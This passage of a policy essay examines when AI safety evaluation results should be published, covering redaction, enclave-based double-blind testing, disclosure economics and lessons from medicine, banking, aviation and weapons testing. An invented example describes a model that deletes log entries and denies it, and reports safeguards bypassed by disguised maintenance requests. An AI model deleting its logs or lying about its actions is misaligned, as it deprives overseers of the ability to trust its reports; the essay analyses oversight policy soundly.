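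There is no reason to delay publishing some findings. If a model deletes its logs and lies about it, the developer may need months of retraining to stop this, but an attacker gains almost nothing from knowing, and customers who trust the model with office work need to know at once. When a finding is held until a repair is made, a fixed publication date matters because the company could otherwise delay indefinitely, and the deadline gives it a reason to hurry.

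### Testing without seeing the model or the questions

Redaction and delay protect information after a test, but companies and testers also have to protect information from each other. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) write in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that previously either the tester had to reveal its questions to the company or the company had to hand over its model's weights to the tester.

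CAISI and OpenMined, a non-profit that makes software for working with private data, agreed to research how to run evaluations when the data, model or test must stay confidential because of trade secrets, data protection or national security. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) announced the agreement on 27 March. The research will use OpenMined's PySyft software and should inform voluntary standards. NIST did not announce a test of any particular model or promise to publish results.

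In PySyft's basic procedure, a researcher proposes a question from a distance and the model's owner approves it, as *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025) explains. A test that hides each side's secrets from the other takes more steps:

1. The company and the tester can each supply a fake version of their material, so that the other side can write code that fits it.
2. One of them rents a secure enclave, a computer whose chips encrypt everything in memory so that even the cloud company running it can't read the contents.
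3. The chip produces a signed fingerprint of the software inside the enclave, and both sides check that it matches what they expect.
4. The company uploads its model and the tester uploads its questions. Each can hide parts of its code, but the hidden parts may use only approved operations that cannot send data out.
5. Both sides review the code and approve it.
6. The enclave runs the test and releases the result to whichever side they have agreed should receive it.

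Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues tried an early version in 2024 with staff from AISI and Anthropic (*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*). As harmless stand-ins, they used GPT-2 (an old public model) and five rows from a biology dataset. The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Transferring the material and running the test took only 1 minute and 11 seconds, and people spent the rest of the time agreeing on what to run.

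In a pilot that Google DeepMind announced in August 2026, Singapore's AI Safety Institute and AVERI, an American organisation that works on AI auditing, tested the commercial model Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that neither tester could see the model's weights and that Google DeepMind could not see their prompts or the model's responses.

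The protection was less complete than "double-blind" suggests. Trask and colleagues acknowledged that Google had kept some proprietary code that nobody else could inspect, and AVERI accepted this. Google's own service also checked the enclave's fingerprint. The design depends on the cloud company and the chip maker not colluding against the users, but in this pilot the cloud company also owned the model. A test on another company's cloud, with an independent check, would be more convincing.

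This technique deals well with leaked questions and stolen weights, but the two sides still choose who receives the result, so a double-blind test could end in a private briefing. The paper on the Gemini pilot describes the procedure and gives no safety scores.

### Three classes of information

Thurnherr proposed a way for the British and American institutes to decide what to share with other countries' institutes. If information would be useful to share, an official asks whether it might be proprietary, and whether a leak could advance AI capabilities or threaten national security. The official puts it in the first class if both answers are clearly no, and in the last class if either is yes. Less certain cases fall in between.

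| Class | Examples | Default |
|---|---|---|
| "No Brainers" | Evaluation standards, testing software, definitions of an AI incident | Share |
| "Gray Area" | Evaluation results after a model's release, detailed test methods, forecasts of AI abilities | Decide case by case |
| "High Trust" | Evaluation results before release, access to unreleased models, model weights, cyber incidents at AI companies | Do not share with the whole network, but perhaps with a trusted ally |

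The same test result moves from "High Trust" to "Gray Area" when the company releases the model. The scheme can't simply become a rule for publication, because the public, unlike an allied institute, can't promise to protect a dangerous detail. Thurnherr thought later work should divide the classes more finely, since results on one subject may be much more sensitive than results on another. A single report can contain material from all three classes.

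### One report, line by line

In the invented water-pump test, suppose the company told the maker of the pump software about the flaw on 1 May, with a 90-day repair window that ends on 30 July. The company releases its model on 1 June, which is the date "now" refers to in the table.

| Line in the full report | Publish | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The model's name, the test dates and the tester's access | Now | The model is on sale, so its existence is no longer secret |
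| With safeguards off, it took control of the pumps in 14 of 50 runs | Now | The score warns defenders and contains no method |
| The company had set its danger threshold at 10 of 50 before the test | Now | Readers can check the company's judgement |
| In 3 of the 50 runs, it deleted log entries and denied this | Now | Customers need to know, and attackers learn little |
| With safeguards on, it complied with disguised requests in 9 of 40 attempts | Now | Customers can see that the safeguards are imperfect |
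| The disguise was a request for routine maintenance | Later, once the company has blocked it | It tells attackers what to try |
| The name of the pump software and a description of its flaw | Later, after the repair window | Utilities need time to install the repair |
| The task text | Later, when the tester retires the test | Developers could train on it |
| The exact prompts that got past the safeguards | Never | Small changes might make them work again, or on another model |
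| Full transcripts of the successful attacks | Never | They could guide attacks on similar equipment |
| The model's size and hidden instructions | Never | They are trade secrets that readers don't need |
| An outside reviewer's opinion of the cuts | Now | It gives readers some reason to trust the redactions |

Readers who knew that the model succeeded in 14 of 50 runs could work out a 95 per cent interval of about 17 to 42 per cent for its success rate. They could also see that the result was above the threshold but that the difference might be due to chance.

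Some people outside the company would still see the "never public" material. The reviewer would read the complete report, and the software maker would get the transcripts it needed for the repair. Industrial equipment can take years to update, so the tester might reasonably extend the delay before publishing the flaw's details. The public would still have the scores from 1 June and could ask why the repair was taking so long.

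The safeguard result is the most debatable line. A company could argue that publishing "9 of 40" would encourage criminals to start guessing disguises before it has blocked this one, although the model would be on sale that day and they could guess anyway. A company that thinks the number is too dangerous to publish has a good reason to postpone the release.

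## What incentives do publication and private briefing create?

The plan to publish the water-pump report works only if the company allows the test. If access is voluntary, the company can refuse it, so publication rules affect how much testing takes place as well as what readers learn from it. Economists have studied a similar problem for decades, asking when a seller who knows a product's faults will reveal them.

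### Why silence should look bad

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) explains the basic argument with a box of apples. Buyers know that the box holds between 0 and 100 apples and that the seller has counted them. The seller cannot lie but can say as little as he likes. If he says nothing, buyers should conclude that the box is empty, because a seller with three apples would have said "at least three". If he says "at least six", there are exactly six, because with seven he would have said "at least seven" and charged more. Since buyers assume the worst that his words allow, he does best by telling them the exact number. Paul Milgrom published a similar result the same year.

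When there are many sellers, the best one discloses its quality to stand apart from the rest. Buyers then think less of every seller that is still silent, which gives the second-best a reason to disclose, and so on until only the worst has nothing to gain by disclosing. Economists call this unravelling. If AI worked this way, customers would treat a missing safeguard score as the worst possible score, so companies would publish any better score, even a poor one, without a law to make them.

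The leading companies behave a little like this. Anthropic and OpenAI put unflattering results in their system cards, and in August 2025 they published findings about each other's models. According to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests*, three of OpenAI's models were more likely than Anthropic's to help with misuse such as making drugs, while Claude sometimes went along with users' delusions. But both companies had agreed to the tests, and the models were already on sale, so a bad result could not delay their release.

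### Why AI companies can stay silent anyway

*Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) lists eight assumptions behind the unravelling result and calls them "often strong". Several do not hold for AI evaluations.

Customers can infer a bad result from a company's silence only if they know its model was tested. In Britain, the government won't say which models AISI is testing, so silence about a model may mean only that nobody has tested it. In an invented example, 100 companies each sell one model. Of these models, 70 are safe and worth 100 each to customers, and 30 are unsafe and worth 40. Experts test half of each group. The 35 companies with good results publish them, and the 15 with bad results say nothing. Customers can't tell those 15 from the 50 companies whose models weren't tested. Of these 65 models, 35 are safe and 30 are unsafe, so their average value is about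 72. A company with a bad result therefore earns 72 by hiding it instead of 40 by admitting it. If customers knew that experts had tested every model, a silent company would earn only 40. An agency could therefore put pressure on companies by listing the models it had tested, even if it published no results.

*Certification Design with Common Values* (2022) studies this mixture of tested and untested sellers, which the economist Ronald Dye described in 1985. It concludes that a profit-maximizing certifier will produce such a mixture, and that the market will learn only part of the truth. A regulator who wanted the market to learn as much as possible would choose a less precise test that more sellers would take. For AI, this suggests that customers could learn more from rough public grades for five companies' models than from a detailed report on one. The paper deals with products in general,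 though, and nobody appears to have tested the idea on AI companies.

The seller's claims also have to be easy to check. Grossman excluded statements such as a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, because nobody can settle what "best" means. A company's statement that the remaining risk from its model is acceptable is hard to check for the same reason.

Products must also differ in only one respect, such as the number of apples. An AI model has separate results for hacking, biology, honesty and safeguards, and a company can choose which to emphasise. *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (Milgrom, 2008) gives the example of a furnace salesman with a chart showing that one model costs less over its lifetime. A careful buyer would wonder what the other charts show, but must know enough about furnaces to ask for them.

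Many buyers have little reason to ask for safety evaluation results. A firm that wants help writing software loses nothing directly if the same model would help a stranger grow a pathogen, so it may not pay more for a model that refuses. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) uses a mathematical model of companies that build products on another company's AI, and finds that the AI provider may spend too little on safety because it does not receive the full benefit. The analysis covers everyday errors such as bad legal advice, not catastrophes or disclosure, so it supports only the narrower point that prices may not reward safety enough.

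Buyers may also be too trusting. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) describes a laboratory game in which one player could reveal information to another or hide it. Players revealed good news and withheld bad news. They decided how much to withhold based on how they expected the other player to react, and on average their expectations were correct. Hiding bad news would not have helped them if the other players had always assumed the worst. People buying AI for a company have more at stake than the players did, but they also have far more complicated information to interpret.

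A law can force disclosure where these conditions fail, but it can also discourage testing. Dranove and Jin describe theoretical work showing that sellers who must publish whatever they find may look less hard. California requires large developers to summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, but each developer writes its own framework for carrying them out. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which preceded that law, noted that developers can disclose only what they know. No evidence has emerged that a company has cut its testing to avoid the law.

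### A worked example

Suppose a company is deciding whether to let a government agency test an unreleased model. The numbers here are invented and could be in millions of dollars. Expert testing is worth 10 to the company. The model has a 0.3 chance of containing a serious flaw, and the testers will find any such flaw. Bad publicity about the flaw would cost the company 40, and repairing it would cost 15. Refusing the test costs nothing.

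| Arrangement | Expected cost to the company | Net gain from joining | What the company does | Chance that the model goes on sale with the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate publication | 0.3 × 40 = 12 | −2 | Refuses the test | 30% |
| Private briefing with no sanction | 0 | 10 | Joins but does not repair | 30% |
| Repair window | 0.3 × 15 = 4.5 | 5.5 | Joins and repairs | 0% |

Immediate publication fails because the company expects to lose 12 and gain only 10. After a private briefing, the company knows about the flaw but saves 15 by not repairing it. With a repair window, the agency publishes the flaw at the deadline if the company hasn't repaired it. Assuming a repaired flaw brings no bad publicity, the company pays 15 for the repair to avoid losing 40.

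The strictest arrangement leaves the public no safer than the most secret one, because the chance of a flawed model on the market is 30 per cent under both. With private briefing, at least some officials know about the flaw and may be able to warn the people most at risk.

The company would still prefer the private briefing, because it gains 10 from that and only 5.5 from the repair window. If one agency insists on a repair window and another agrees to keep its findings private, the company will choose the second. It would choose between private evaluators in the same way, so the repair window works only if no equally useful tester offers the company better terms.

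### Where the repair window fails

The result depends heavily on the assumption that the publicity loss disappears once the company has repaired the flaw. Newspapers might report the flaw anyway, and some customters might leave. If the company loses 20 in business this way and spends 15 on the repair, a flaw costs it 35, and its expected cost rises to 10.5. That is more than the 10 it gains from testing, so it refuses. The company would refuse whenever the remaining loss exceeded about 18.3, which is less than half of the original 40.

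OpenAI's experience suggests that some bad publicity continues even after a flaw is fixed. The Australian government had confirmed the flaw in its Medicare portal before the public heard about the breach, but reporters could still write about OpenAI's long delay. Nobody has published an estimate of how much business a company loses because of such coverage, so the real figure could be above or below the break-even point.

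Some flaws also take too long to repair. If the company cannot stop its model from deleting logs before the deadline, the repair window only delays publication, so the expected cost returns to 12 and the company refuses.

A tester also needs time to check that a repair works. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that AISI could not properly test the final version of the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and concludes that the public had only OpenAI's word that the safeguards worked. In the example, if the tester could not properly check the repair, the company could make a cheap, ineffective one and still avoid the publicity.

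Attackers may not wait for the deadline either. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) uses game theory to study the release of models that can find software flaws. As searching for flaws gets cheaper, an attacker will find one whether or not anybody discloses it, so a delay no longer protects the defender. Defenders still get a head start if they can use the newest model before attackers have anything as good. This is an argument for short repair windows and early access for defenders, although a shorter window also makes it harder for the company to finish the repair in time.

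Immediate publication also looks better if the example is changed so that the agency announces which companies refused. If refusing then meant losing 5, a company would accept immediate publication and lose only 2. Any penalty above 2 would be enough. A law could also remove the choice. The FRONTIER AI Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, would require large developers to undergo an assessment by licensed independent organisations every six months, according to Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*.

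Even then, a company that has to allow a test could try to make it a weak one. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) studies how far more data or computing power can make up for an auditor's limited access to a model. Its procedure should help auditors negotiate when a company refuses access to the model's internals. But the company could use the same knowledge to offer whichever resource is least likely to reveal a flaw.

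Models of this kind are still mostly theoretical in AI. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) outlines a simulation in which a company promises a certain amount of safety work, a regulator later checks whether it kept the promise, and the company faces a penalty if it didn't. The paper presents this as a case others could study and gives no results for it.

### How companies have behaved

If the example is right, companies will welcome expert testers but try to control what the testers publish. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* gives some evidence of this. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access much like an employee's. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said these evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Yet two people familiar with the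 negotiations told Reuters that as late as 5 October both companies were seeking strict control over publication.

Anthropic disputed that this described all its discussions. It told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before would decide what to publish, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new firms. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major cuts. One of Reuters' sources said talks between Anthropic and some evaluators had progressed by 8 October.

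The companies may have feared bad publicity, but they were also worried that evaluators might carry trade secrets to rivals. Both explanations could be true, because information that helps a reader judge a model's danger may also help a competitor copy the model. Reuters noted that the companies might soon sell shares to the public at valuations of a trillion dollars or more. Such a sale would probably raise the cost of an embarrassing report far more than the value of expert advice.

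METR's public Frontier Risk Report is evidence that companies do not always insist on control. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) point out in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR private information for the report without requiring a right to approve the text. METR did remove some supporting context without marking each omission. Joining together may have made it easier for these competitors to accept the terms, since a company that refused would have stood out.

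Charnock and colleagues compare four levels of disclosure, from complete silence to a detailed report. They expect, from reasoning rather than measurement, that companies will be less willing to take part as disclosure increases. They also discuss an exit clause that would let a company block the findings as long as the public still learned the review's purpose and dates. Such a clause might lead more companies to take part, and it could restore some of the pressure to disclose in Grossman's argument, because readers would know that a test had taken place. But Charnock and colleagues warn that people might mistake a bare announcement of a review for a clean result. An announcement that the company had blocked the findings would be harder to misread.

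Control over publication can also affect what evaluators hear. OpenAI dismissed three employees in autumn 2026, and two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI disputed this and said the three had broken its rules on sensitive information. Outsiders can't tell who is right. But Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. If that is true, evaluators will learn less from OpenAI's staff, whatever the reason for the dismissals.

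Independent researchers face a similar risk. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) cites earlier work showing that people who probe a company's models may lose their accounts or receive legal threats. Companies could ease that fear without a new law by promising in advance not to punish good-faith testing, as *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes. Companies also fear that a published flaw could help somebody sue them. Participants in a workshop described in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) suggested protecting companies that report risks early. Such protection would lower the publicity cost in the example, but if it covered the harm as well as the report, it could also weaken victims' claims.

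Paying for a review gives a company still more influence. Kalkar and colleagues argue that the developer sets the terms whether it invites an evaluator or hires one. Even honest auditors can produce a misleading picture if a company can choose among their reports. In another invented case, a model has a serious flaw and each of three auditors has an independent 70 per cent chance of finding it. All three will find it only about 34 per cent of the time, so a company that hired all three and published the most favourable report could show the public a clean one about 66 per cent of the time. Dranove and Jin describe theoretical work that reaches the same conclusion about ratings in general. There is no public evidence that an AI company has done this, but the White House accord would allow it, since companies choose their own auditors and do not have to publish anything.

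### Why a company might publish bad news

Some critics think companies advertise their models by calling them dangerous. A model that can break into a well-defended network sounds impressive to banks, armies and investors. AISI's results for Claude Mythos Preview make it unlikely that Anthropic made up the model's abilities, but they do not show why it publicized them so widely.

Marketing alone does not explain the alarming results in OpenAI's Astra card. The Critical rating for hacking might attract some customers by showing what the model can do, but OpenAI also admitted that its monitoring is weak, which a company interested only in marketing would have kept quiet.

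A company might publish embarrassing results to build a reputation for honesty, so that people believe its good results too. It might also fear that staff or outside testers will reveal the problem first, or want to avoid a fine in California for misleading statements. These motives would all produce much the same system card, so readers cannot tell from the published record which motives a company had. Such disclosures do show that the expected loss from publication is sometimes small enough for a company to bear.

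Companies such as OpenAI, which supported CAISI, also have reasons to want a well-funded government tester. Good testers find flaws the company has missed, and their approval is more convincing than the company's own. A careful company also gains from a test that a careless rival would fail. A less generous explanation is that a respected federal tester could weaken the case for stricter laws or share the blame if something went wrong. None of these benefits requires the tester to publish. A company could tell its customers that the government had tested its model, and most would probably be reassured even if the report was secret.

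### What agencies gain and lose by staying silent

An agency that depends on companies for voluntary access has a reason to avoid offending them. AISI has still published critical reports on Anthropic and OpenAI models, but fear of offending companies could have influenced which results it left unpublished.

METR, a non-government tester, admitted that it edited parts of the Hugging Face report with future invitations in mind, which is the clearest evidence that testers hold back. RBC-Ukraine's *Контроль замість безпеки*, which summarises Reuters' reporting, adds that OpenAI changed the report's structure, tone and emphasis. The investigators maintained that their main conclusions remained intact. More than 200 researchers have since signed an open letter calling for fully independent reviews and protection against retaliation by companies.

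Officials may also fear blame. If an agency publishes a reassuring result and the model later causes a disaster, everyone can see the mistake, while a private briefing hides it from most people. But publication can also protect an agency, because a company that ignores a public warning will take most of the blame for what follows. AISI's frank account of its July incident doesn't show how it would handle a mistake that only its staff had noticed.

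Officials have another reason to keep results secret, because having a report that nobody else has can make them useful to ministers and give them influence inside government. The struggle over CAISI suggests that officials value control over testing. But an agency can lose support through secrecy, because its defenders need published work to point to, as Senator Budd did with the DeepSeek reports.

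Agencies and companies also draw on the same small group of experts. An evaluator who hopes to work at OpenAI soon may hesitate to embarrass it. Charnock and colleagues suggest a waiting period before evaluators can join a company they have assessed or one of its competitors, like those required of nuclear inspectors and bank supervisors, but warn that it would make recruitment harder. Ties to a company can also count against an official, which may be why CAISI's director from Anthropic served only briefly.

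An agency may find it easier to criticise foreign models than domestic ones, because its government wants domestic companies to succeed and foreign companies have little say over its budget. CAISI's reports since 2025 fit this prediction, but a need to protect American companies' secrets could also explain them. Open-weight models offer a way to separate the two explanations, because American companies release some too and CAISI could test those without anyone's permission. None of CAISI's four known reports on particular models covers an American open-weight model, which is slight evidence of favouritism, though four reports are very few to judge by.

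Britain is a weaker comparison. AISI has not singled out a model from Google DeepMind, which is based in London, but it has not singled out a closed model from Meta or xAI either, so the omission need not reflect national loyalty.

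## What happened in other fields when safety tests were published or withheld?

Nobody has yet measured how publishing results changes the way AI companies test their models. Medicine, banking, aviation and the military have faced the choice between publishing and withholding test results for decades, and their records show some of the effects of each.

### Antidepressants in the regulator's files and in the journals

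A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States has to send the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) all its studies of the drug's safety and effectiveness. Begley points out in *antidepressants beware the file drawer effect* that no law made companies publish those studies where doctors could read them. The FDA therefore had a complete set of trials, while journals contained only those that companies and editors had chosen to publish.

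For *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (2008), Turner, Matthews and colleagues collected the FDA's reviews of 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, involving 12,564 patients, and looked for a journal article on each trial to compare with the FDA's review. They obtained some of the reviews through the Freedom of Information Act, according to NEJM Clinician.

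| The FDA's verdict on the trial | Trials | Published, matching the verdict | Published as if positive | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | Not applicable | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |

A doctor who read every article would have found 51 trials, of which 48 (94 per cent) seemed to show that the drug worked. In the FDA's files, 38 of 74 trials (51 per cent) did. All 12 drugs still did better than a placebo when the researchers combined the FDA's data, so the journals had exaggerated a real benefit. The exaggeration varied by drug, which matters to a doctor choosing between them. *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials* reports that the measured benefit was 10 per cent smaller in the FDA's data than in the journals for one drug and 41 per cent smaller for another.

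The study could not establish whether companies had failed to submit the bad results or journals had rejected them. Either way, doctors were not well informed, even though the regulator was.

Trial registration was meant to fix this. Researchers enter a trial in a public database before it starts, so that anyone can see if the results never appear or the main measure of success changes during the trial. By the time of the 2008 study, 12 journals had agreed to accept only trials registered in advance, according to KFF Health News' *Pharmaceutical Companies Often Do Not Publish Negative Results From Clinical Trials*. A 2007 federal law also required companies to register most trials beyond the earliest phase and to post many of the results within a year.

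Reporting has improved since then. Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) repeated the comparison for 30 trials of four newer antidepressants. Journals had accurately reported 7 of the 15 negative or questionable trials, compared with about one in ten of the older ones. The gap between the drugs' benefit in journal articles and in FDA data had halved. The study covered only four drugs of one type, so it can't prove that trial registration caused the improvement. Compliance with reporting law has also been poor. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020) found that 41 per cent of 4,209 trials legally due to report had done so on time.

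Turner could count the missing trials because the FDA had a complete list of trials. For AI, outsiders know only roughly how many tests AISI and CAISI have each run, so they can't tell which results are missing. A public register of planned evaluations would provide that list without revealing any test questions.

A registration rule for AI safety tests would need to be narrower than the one for medicines. A drug trial takes years and has a main measure of success fixed in advance, while an AI company may run thousands of informal tests on a model in a week. Registering all of them would be pointless, but a company could register the tests it intends to rely on when deciding whether to release the model, along with the threshold for each.

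### The 2009 bank stress test

American examiners regularly inspect banks' loans and accounts and grade what they find. The grades are confidential, and a bank may not publish its own. The main reason is that a published warning could start a run and destroy a bank that might have recovered in a few months. Suppose a bank owes its depositors $100 million and holds loans worth $105 million, so it is solvent. If frightened depositors all want their money tomorrow and the bank has to sell its loans at 80 cents on the dollar, it raises only $84 million and collapses.

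A stress test estimates how much a bank would lose in a severe recession. In early 2009, during the financial crisis, American supervisors tested the 19 largest banking companies and published each company's results by name. They estimated that the 19 could lose about $600 billion over two years, and told ten of them to raise a total of about $75 billion in extra capital.

In *The Information Value of the Stress Test and Bank Opacity* (2010), Peristiani, Morgan and Savino, three economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, studied how investors reacted to the stress test. They used an event study, which compares a share's actual return around an announcement with the return expected from the wider market's movements. If the market's rise implies a gain of 1 per cent for a bank's shares and they fall by 3 per cent, the abnormal return is minus 4 per cent. The economists found that investors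 had largely worked out which banks would fall short, but not by how much. Abnormal returns were worse for banks whose shortfalls were larger than investors had expected. The economists concluded that the test had helped to calm the panic by giving investors information they lacked.

That conclusion is based on 19 companies and one episode. The Treasury had also promised capital to any of the banks that could not raise it privately, and that promise may have calmed investors as much as the test results did. Nine of the ten banks with capital shortfalls had filled them by November 2009, and the tenth, the car lender GMAC, needed more government money.

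In July 2010, European supervisors published test results for 91 banks, only seven of which had failed. Irish banks that had passed needed a rescue within months. The test was lenient, and publishing its results gave investors false comfort, at least for a while.

Goldstein and Sapra (2014) set out the theory in *Should Banks' Stress Test Results be Disclosed?* They favour disclosure overall because it makes the financial system more stable, but they describe four ways in which it can do harm:

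- Banks protect one another by lending to those that turn out to be short of money. Once everyone knows in advance which bank will be short, nobody wants to lend to it, and the protection disappears.
- Bank managers may choose investments that look good in the test over ones that are better in the long run.
- Investors may overreact to a public number because each expects the others to act on it.
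- Traders may stop doing their own research. Supervisors then lose a source of information, since they also learn about banks from market prices.

Flannery, Hirtle and Kovner (2017) studied American bank stress tests and found no sign that disclosing the results had reduced private research.

The argument about bank runs applies only weakly to AI, because a customer who stops using a model does not make it more dangerous for other users, whereas a depositor who leaves weakens the bank for everyone who stays. An attacker who reads about a weak safeguard might make the model more dangerous, though withholding the method removes much of that risk. Goldstein and Sapra's point about managers applies more strongly, because a developer can train a model to do well on a known test. For years the Federal Reserve published banks' results but kept parts of its stress-test models secret, partly so that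 banks could not tailor their business to them. AISI does something similar when it publishes a score but withholds the questions.

The 2009 test also came with a remedy. Investors learned how much capital a bank lacked and that the Treasury would supply it if nobody else did. A report that an AI model deletes its logs would inform people, but it might not reassure them if no fix was expected and no agency could require one.

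### Near-misses and crashes

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Investigators learned that a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the same high ground. The crew had told United, which warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA's pilots.

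The Federal Aviation Administration set up a reporting scheme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could take away their licences. NASA, which has no power over pilots, took over collecting the reports in 1976 and has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System ever since.

Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can send NASA reports of what went wrong. Analysts read each report, call the sender if they need more detail, and warn the FAA or others if the danger is urgent. They then remove anything that could identify the people involved and return the slip with the sender's name on it. Many of the anonymous reports go into a database that anyone can search.

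The FAA may not use these reports to punish people, except in cases involving accidents or crimes. If it learns of a violation in another way, it will still waive the penalty for someone who sent NASA a report within ten days, provided the mistake was unintentional and the person has had no recent violations. NASA has received around two million reports. It warns that they can't be used to calculate how often a problem occurs, because people choose whether to report and NASA doesn't verify each account.

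A different body, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), investigates crashes. It has been independent of the Transportation Department since 1975. It can demand records and testimony, and it publishes its evidence, its finding on the probable cause, and its recommendations. The airline and the manufacturer send technical experts to help, but the board writes the conclusions. It cannot order the FAA to make changes, but the Transportation Department must respond to its recommendations within 90 days. Courts cannot admit the board's report as evidence in a suit for damages, which makes it easier for companies to cooperate.

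In aviation, confidential reporting brings in mistakes that people would not otherwise admit. Public investigations establish what happened in fatal accidents, name those involved, and let outsiders ask whether anyone ignored a warning. In January 2025, an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington's National Airport, killing 67 people. The NTSB reviewed records of earlier flights and found 85 occasions between October 2021 and December 2024 when an airliner and a helicopter near the airport came within 1,500 feet of each other horizontally and 200 feet vertically. The FAA had access to such data and had not acted on it. It closed the stretch of helicopter route involved after the NTSB published its findings.

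AI companies in 2026 behaved much like United in 1974. OpenAI reported a flaw in its package server to the maker and fixed its own copy, but other developers running similar tests heard nothing for weeks. A neutral office that took reports from developers' staff could have warned them without naming the company. It might also hear from people who are now afraid to talk to outside evaluators.

However, anonymity would be harder to preserve in AI than in aviation. Thousands of aircraft land every day, so a report about a misread chart could come from almost anyone. Only a few companies run a thousand agents at once, so a reader of an anonymous report about an incident on that scale could probably guess which company was involved.

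AI most clearly lacks an investigator like the NTSB, which doesn't let Boeing decide which part of a crash it examines. METR and Redwood investigated the Hugging Face attack because OpenAI invited them, and OpenAI decided which questions they could ask.

### The Pentagon's missing test reports

Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983, after scandals over badly tested weapons such as the M16 rifle, which jammed in Vietnam. The office checks whether new weapons work in realistic combat conditions. On 30 July 2026 it restricted access to 25 years of unclassified annual reports, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon removes decades of weapon test reports from public view* (2026). Readers now need a military identity card, which the government issues only after an FBI background check. Officials ended public access on their own authority, as with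 the halt at CAISI, but this time they gave a reason, saying they feared adversaries would use AI to analyse the reports.

The office has stronger legal protection than any AI testing body in Britain or the United States. Under Title 10 of the U.S. Code, the director is independent of the officials who buy weapons, can see any Pentagon record needed for the job, and sends an annual report to Congress and the defence secretary at the same time. If that report is classified or otherwise restricted, the director must also give Congress an unclassified, unrestricted version.

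Another section of the U.S. Code requires the defence secretary to post reports to Congress on a public website "to the maximum extent practicable". It exempts classified and proprietary material, and anything the secretary withholds in the interest of national security. Greg Williams of the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, called the law's language "extraordinarily plain" in the Bloomberg report that The Straits Times carried. POGO (2026) says the removal appears to violate the law.

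The law may be less clear than that. The secretary could invoke the national security exemption, although the Pentagon's reported statement attributes the restriction to the testing director, Amy Henninger, and does not mention a decision by the secretary. The duty to post reports online also dates only from December 2013, so it may not cover the older half of the collection. A general worry about AI is harder to accept as a reason for withdrawing every report, including those that officials had already cleared for the public.

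The removal was also incomplete, which was careless if the files were dangerous enough to withdraw. POGO found that on 17 August the files were still accessible on the Pentagon's website through direct links, and it has since posted its own copies. Responsible Statecraft's *Why would the Pentagon want to hide weapons testing results?* reports that a defence official did not deny this or make clear whether future reports would be public.

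Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, both Democrats, wrote to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, on 12 August, arguing that Congress had always intended the unclassified reports to be public (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026). They asked him to restore the reports at once and to explain by 26 August what analysis the decision was based on. At Henninger's nomination hearing in 2025, Warren had asked for a promise that the reports would inform the public as much as possible, and Henninger had answered "Yes, Senator."

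Much of the letter concerned the office's capacity to test weapons. Hegseth had cut its authorised civilian posts from 126 to 30 in May 2025. Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that the number of weapons programmes the office oversees fell from 265 to 173 in a year. Some of the programmes it no longer oversees had finished testing or been cancelled. But *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, found that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise for some programmes. It warned that faulty weapons were more likely to reach troops, but did not identify a case in which this had happened.

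In early 2022 the Pentagon's weapons testing office issued one edition of its report for the public and a fuller, restricted one for Congress and the Pentagon. The public edition left out how many F-35 fighters were ready to fly missions and which versions of the aircraft performed better, according to Military Times' *Pentagon says it will reopen weapons testing reports to public* (2023). Those details would interest an enemy, but also taxpayers, who are funding a programme that costs more than a trillion dollars. Congress tightened the law on restricted editions, and in January 2023 the Pentagon, under pressure from Congress, promised to return to a single detailed public report.

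Congress may press harder in 2027. The Democrats won both chambers in November, and Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) explains that most of the party's senior members on the armed services subcommittees are in line to chair them. That should include Warren and Norcross. The next annual report is due on 31 January. But War on the Rocks' *The Next Congress Needs to Reclaim Its Oversight* argues that Congress can't legally force a disobedient administration to follow its statutes and has to rely on hearings, impeachment or its control of spending.

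This is the closest of the four cases to AI, and the least encouraging. A legal duty did not keep the reports online, but it gave the objectors a specific requirement to cite, and it entitles Congress to an unrestricted version every year. Senator Budd had neither advantage when he asked the White House to let CAISI publish.

### When confidentiality worked

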